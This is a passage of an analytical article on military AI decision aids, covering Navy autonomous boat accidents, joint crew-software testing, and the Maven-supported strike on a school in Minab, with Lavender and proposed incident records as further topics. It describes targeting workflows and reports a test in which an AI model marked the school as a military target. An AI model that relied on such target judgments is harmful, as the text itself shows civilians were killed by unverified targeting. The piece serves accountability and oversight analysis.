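An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures combined with human error caused both the June and July accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. Without the investigators' findings, outsiders cannot tell whether crews ignored a written step or had none to follow. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but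 gave no reason.

Tests are partly meant to bring out accidents like these, because a faulty launch procedure does far less harm off California than in a battle near Taiwan. Clark, who argued for fewer human steps with the same kind of drones, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do. An accident helps the Navy only if later crews change how they work because of it.

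Civilian authorities are also still learning how to oversee autonomous and remotely controlled vessels. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* instructs staff on how to supervise them, and the service expects the experience to help it accommodate them safely. A voluntary international code for autonomous cargo ships began to apply in July 2026, but it does not directly cover the operations in the Coast Guard's instruction.

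### From an accident to a new manual

The Navy did not describe the procedures it added after the towing accident. It disclosed more about an older accident that did not involve AI, so readers can trace how a lesson from that accident entered the manual.

In 2020 an amphibious assault vehicle, an armoured vehicle that carries marines between ship and shore, sank during training and people died. The findings of an investigation by the Navy's 3rd Fleet led to changes in the Wet Well Manual, which contains the rules for launching and recovering craft from amphibious ships. According to *Navy Investigation into Deadly AAV Mishap Finds Issues But No Direct Link* (2021), the Navy would no longer let another vehicle of the same type serve as the safety boat. Such a vehicle would share the weaknesses of the craft it was there to rescue.

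The U.S. Navy also clarified how a ship must keep control of the vehicles and required commanding officers to take a course in amphibious warfare before taking command. Units also had to submit a joint communications plan before any operation with the vehicles. This last rule is the hardest to forget because an operation cannot properly begin without the plan, whereas a revision to a manual has an effect only if somebody reads it.

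The changes took more than a year, and adopting them does not prove that the new rules prevent accidents. The Navy's investigators found problems but no direct link between them and the sinking. Still, the investigators' lesson became part of a manual, a course and a condition for starting work.

Army lessons can get lost between publications. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) presents observers' lessons from the four Warfighter exercises, each as an observation, a discussion and a recommendation. One lesson concerns units' continued trouble with the operational framework, a way of dividing the battlefield into deep, close and rear areas so that each headquarters knows what it is responsible for.

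The Army's main operations manual explained the framework in October 2022, but the circular for training large headquarters in command and control dated from April 2019 and did not explicitly include it. More than two years after the new manual came out, the observers were advising leaders to stress the framework while using the old training tables. Revising the circular would reach every unit that trains from it, including those whose leaders have not read the observers' advice.

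With AI systems, a lesson must also reach the software's developers. The DASH organisers put operators and developers on the same floor, so that an operator can point out a bad plan and a developer can start fixing the software straight away. This is much faster than revising a manual. However, if they fix a fault without recording it, a crew still using the old version will not know to look for that fault.

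### Testing the crew and the software together

A software improvement can make a tested procedure wrong, as with the stop button that crews had learned to press twice. Such improvements can be large and sudden. In DASH 2, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 plans from the old version are bad, mostly because it ignores cloud, and the crew's checklist concentrates on weather. The crew catches 90 percent of the bad plans and approves three. An update fixes the weather fault, so that only 10 plans in 100 are bad, mostly because the aircraft would run short of fuel. The old checklist barely mentions fuel, and the crew has grown used to good plans, so it catches only 60 percent and approves four. A new checklist that concentrates on fuel would catch 80 percent of bad plans from the old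 version and 90 percent from the new one. With these invented figures, the bad plans that a crew approves out of every 100 are:

| | Old checklist | New checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 3 | 6 |
| New software | 4 | 1 |

Testers who changed only the software would conclude that the update had made things worse, and those who changed only the checklist would reject the new checklist too. To find that the new software and new checklist work best together, they would have to test both at once. A developer who tested the software without a crew would see bad plans fall by two thirds and have no reason to suspect a problem.

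Interchangeable tools require more testing. The Air Force wants to be able to replace any of its three linked tools when a better one appears. With three competing products for each job, there would be 27 combinations, and each might fail in its own way. Crews could not practise with all of them, so a commander could approve a few combinations that crews had tested and require a new trial before anyone swapped a tool.

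CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) agrees with Hawley and Ding that developers should involve operators early. It also recommends that developers, testers and operators keep revising what they measure as ideas about the mission change, because a program can score well on technical measures without helping a unit in the field. For DASH, that could mean measuring the share of bad plans that a crew approves instead of the share of plans that are usable. CNAS would also require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, since testers cannot look for the typical faults of an AI component they do not know about.

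CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, partly because they pose a different risk to human life than crewed aircraft or ships do. This could allow more trials and ease the shortage of repetitions. But the captain thrown into the water in June was on the boat next to the drone, so the rules should depend on who is nearby. A trial in an empty stretch of sea could reasonably proceed with fewer precautions than a tow through a marina.

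Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of weapons, but a service that wants a system quickly has a reason to set itself an easy test. The Pentagon's operational test office, which is independent of the services, oversees their tests partly to prevent this. The Pentagon shrank the office in 2025, and it is unclear how many joint trials of crews and software it can still oversee. If it cannot cover them, the services will increasingly have to judge their own procedures, as the Air Force does in the DASH trials.

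## AI-supported targeting in combat

The DASH trials took place in simulations, but American forces already use a similar decision aid in war, Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data sources into one picture for commanders and helps their staff choose targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

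### From a database record to a missile

Some targets enter Maven as new detections, for example when software picks out a vehicle in an aerial image. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 suggested that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, and fewer than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software may have improved since then. Either way, an officer can check a detected vehicle by looking at the image.

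Buildings are harder to check this way. A barracks and a school may have similar roofs, so the officer relies on a database record of what the building is for. The Minab school entered Maven through such a record, which still described the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them and plan the attack, including fuel and munitions, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. People are supposed to check a target at several points before anyone fires. The table draws on Bloomberg's descriptions of the process and of the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine.

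| Stage | What people check | Is the check required? | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database record | Whether the site is still what the record describes | It is part of analysts' regular work | Satellite images and other intelligence, which may be old |
| Target list | Whether an attack would serve the operation's aims | It is a normal part of planning | Maven's combined picture, including the database record |
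| Target vetting | Whether the intelligence is accurate | No, the commander may order it | New images and any disagreement between analysts |
| Civilian-harm review | Which civilians are nearby and whether a safer attack is possible | No, but it had become routine | A map of the civilian surroundings |
| Approval | Whether the target is military or civilian | Yes | Mostly the results of the earlier stages |

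A commander may therefore skip the two checks best suited to discovering that a base has become a school. The launch crew comes last, but sailors who fire a cruise missile from far away cannot see the building.

Bloomberg's sources said that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes in the preparations for the attack on Iran. It is unclear how long anyone spent approving a single target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If ten officers had spent three 12-hour days checking 1,000 targets, they would have had about 22 minutes per target. An officer could study an existing satellite image in that time, but could not order a new one and receive it.

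Staff could use the time Maven saves to look for evidence that a target is wrong, but commanders can also use that time to attack sooner or add more targets.

### The strike on Minab

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command. The findings reached Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination, according to Egypt Independent. In May, Cooper said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

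In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence act both contain language meant to force the report's release. The Pentagon still hadn't stated the causes on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on The Atlantic. The public therefore knows about the findings mainly from officials who spoke anonymously.

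In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it.

#### How old was the information?

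The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and a fence between the school and the base by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The school apparently had separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

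An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. However, the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Others reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected its database entry.

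The same article cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. Newer images would have helped, but images from 2019 should already have shown the walls and the playground. The more basic failure was that nobody corrected the record to match the older images.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. Checking a target against those lists is therefore not fully independent of the target record. An analyst who never learns that a base has become a school will not remove it from the target list or add it to a no-strike list.

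#### Checks that did not stop the strike

Straight Arrow News summarises a more troubling account from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review, and senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two sources said commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If the account is true, better warnings alone would not have prevented the school strike.

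Bloomberg reported that Central Command vetted targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. But the public does not know whether anyone vetted the school's record or, if they did, why they missed the playground.

Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Officials also chose not to involve the team in planning, so restoring its staff would not have been enough. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had adopted such teams in recent years, along with the practices of using multiple intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught this mistake, but mapping the civilian surroundings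 was part of the team's job, and the school was easy to find. It had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur.

### The part AI played

The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. A person who believes the software checks for old data will take the absence of a warning to mean that the data is current. Researchers have produced this error of omission in experiments.

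Palantir says it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. The company and the officials could therefore both be right, if Maven worked as specified but its users relied on a check it did not perform.

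Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Their view is compatible with the officials' account, because relying too much on a program is a human mistake.

The published evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and reports Cooper's statement that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The school became one of the recommended targets for the first day, but it is unclear whether Maven's ranking moved it up the list or a planner put it there. There is also no public evidence that a language model misread the site. The New York Times describes Anthropic's model Claude as working with Maven to identify points of interest, but not as creating targets directly.

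The mistake could have happened without AI. In the mid-2010s, before the military had Maven, some American target data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. Starting in 2017, it took more than a year to update critical target information for North Korea.

AI may still have made the error more likely without producing any wrong output. If planners could not have prepared 1,000 targets in time by hand, they would have had to choose fewer, and might have left out the school or examined it for longer. A record of who opened the school's file, for how long, and what warnings appeared on the screen would help settle this. The Pentagon may have such a record, but it has not published one.

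### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Most of the dispute over Minab concerns what people failed to notice about a place. An earlier dispute, over the Israeli system Lavender, concerns how long officers spent checking whether a person was a legitimate target.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that an AI system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the names were wrong.

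The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and further restrictions.

The army and the officers disagree about what the software is, and their statements alone cannot resolve that. Their descriptions of the human check conflict less directly, because the army described the rule and the officers described what happened in practice. Snook's work on the Black Hawk shootdown shows that practice can drift away from the rules. But six anonymous officers may not represent the whole army, and outsiders cannot inspect the records that would show how long the analysts' checks took.

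If the officers are right, the check was weak because of what it tested as well as how little time it took. Suppose a program marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, 20 women and 80 men. An officer who confirms only that each person is a man removes the 20 women. That leaves 80 errors among 980 names, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 8 percent. Spending a full minute on the same check would not remove any more errors.

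A better check would need far more staff time. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers working 12 hours a day could finish in under two days. At ten minutes per name, the same officers would need 51 days. A commander who orders a thorough check must therefore provide more people, accept fewer targets or wait longer. Otherwise, the officers will probably shorten the check.

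### What better procedures would require

In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), Probasco, Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommend limiting what decision aids like these are used for, training their users, naming a responsible officer in each unit and recording incidents. These recommendations predate the Minab strike.

Limiting scope could mean allowing Maven to rank a building for attack only if somebody has confirmed its use within the past 90 days. This rule would have kept the Minab record out of the ranking until somebody reviewed it. The delay would be a moderate drawback for fixed sites, since a building will still be there tomorrow, while a mobile missile launcher may not. Planners had a reason to hurry, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, but they could have checked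 the buildings on the list before the war began.

Training could address the false belief about stale data by including records of sites that have visibly become civilian and letting Maven process them without a warning. The Berlin experiments suggest that this works better than a sentence in the manual.

The responsible officer would have to know what the software does and doesn't check. At Central Command, that officer could have asked Palantir whether Maven looked for outdated records and passed the answer on to every shift. The officer would also need the authority to hold a target until somebody had answered any warning about it, because commanders who were willing to approve records flagged as outdated might also have ignored an adviser.

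#### Automated cross-checks

Some targeting experts hope for more automation, such as a program that compares every target with public sources like Google Maps and sends any discrepancy to a person. The Pentagon introduced a similar effort in June 2026. After the strike, Palantir also added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to rule a target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

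The case for such checks is strong because a program can search every record, which a small team cannot do. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites. A program flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 (10 percent) of the other 990, so people have to examine 108 targets instead of 1,000. At an hour per target, ten people working 12-hour days could finish in one day instead of more than eight. The program still misses one civilian site, so it should add to the normal checks, not replace them.

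Public maps also have the advantage of being independent of MIDB. An enemy could label a base as a school on a map, but that would only prompt a person to check the site more closely. The greater danger is that staff come to treat an unflagged target as safe to strike, as some apparently did with Maven.

A recent test shows why the Pentagon should measure these tools before relying on them. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes an experiment by Vals, a company that evaluates AI. Researchers gave several models public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. In the photographs, a wall separated the Minab school from the base. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials when told that the images were real, more often than any other model. Anthropic called the results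 unacceptable.

The experiment does not show that any of these models played a part in the strike. The researchers also asked the models to find targets, not to look for reasons to spare one, as a cross-check would. They counted a box drawn around the school as a mistake, so a model that outlined the whole area might have failed without singling out the building. A program that could also read map labels might do much better. But a model that cannot recognise a school from a wall and a playground should not be the only check on whether a building is civilian.

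If commanders approved targets despite warnings, as CNN reported, they may also disregard a further warning. The software could instead hold a flagged record until a named officer enters the date of a new image and a reason for keeping the target. A commander could still override the hold, but investigators would know who did so and why.

### Why there is no error rate yet

The public cannot calculate an error rate for AI-supported targeting because it knows neither the number of mistakes nor the number of times people used the system.

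Brian Hudson writes in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Dividing the one school by this figure gives less than 0.01 percent, which should not be taken as Maven's error rate. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in October about a continuing pattern of civilian casualties, and each case would need its own investigation. Mistakes that kill nobody, such as a missile hitting an empty warehouse listed as a weapons store, may never come to light.

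The count of "supported" strikes is also of little use because the word is too vague. Maven might have proposed a target, ranked it, chosen the weapon or only shown it on a map. If investigators confirmed five wrong targets among the 13,500 strikes, the error rate would be about 0.04 percent. But the same five confirmed mistakes would also be consistent with a higher rate among strikes in which staff relied on Maven to check the target. If investigators had missed another five, and all ten came from 2,000 such strikes, the rate for those strikes would be 0.5 percent, more than 13 times as high.

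Even an accurate rate would not show whether Maven made targeting safer. If Maven supported almost every strike, there are hardly any similar strikes without it to compare. Earlier wars are a poor comparison because the targets, the pace and the civilian-harm teams were different.

Secrecy makes independent counting harder. Armed forces have good reasons to hide how they find targets, since an enemy could use the information to avoid attack. But the Pentagon has also restricted ordinary oversight. According to 72news.ru, it stopped supporting congressional visits to Central Command's region unless Hegseth personally approved them, and refused Senator Chris Murphy's request to see the command's base in Qatar.

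The incident records that CSET recommends could start to fill the gap without revealing targets to the public. For each mistake or near miss, a unit could record the software version, the age of the data, the time each reviewer spent and which check failed or succeeded. To calculate error rates, it would also have to count the targets handled without a mistake or near miss. The anomalies that Maven's new functions have caught belong in these records, because each may be a mistake that the old process would have missed.

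Armed forces have no shared system for collecting such reports. A command in the Pacific may therefore repeat an error that Central Command has already understood, and allies who use similar software may never hear of it. In civil aviation, American pilots can report their own near misses confidentially to a NASA programme, which reduces the fear of blame by removing their names before sharing the lessons. A military version could keep the reports classified and still circulate them among the units that use the same software.

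Hudson proposes borrowing the "error budget" from software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level and resumes when it understands the problem. For Maven, a single strike on a school could be enough to suspend new uses until investigators found the cause. Applying this rule requires an honest report of the first serious mistake, but not a known error rate. But commanders would be reluctant to slow down in the middle of a war, so someone outside the operation would need the power to enforce the pause.
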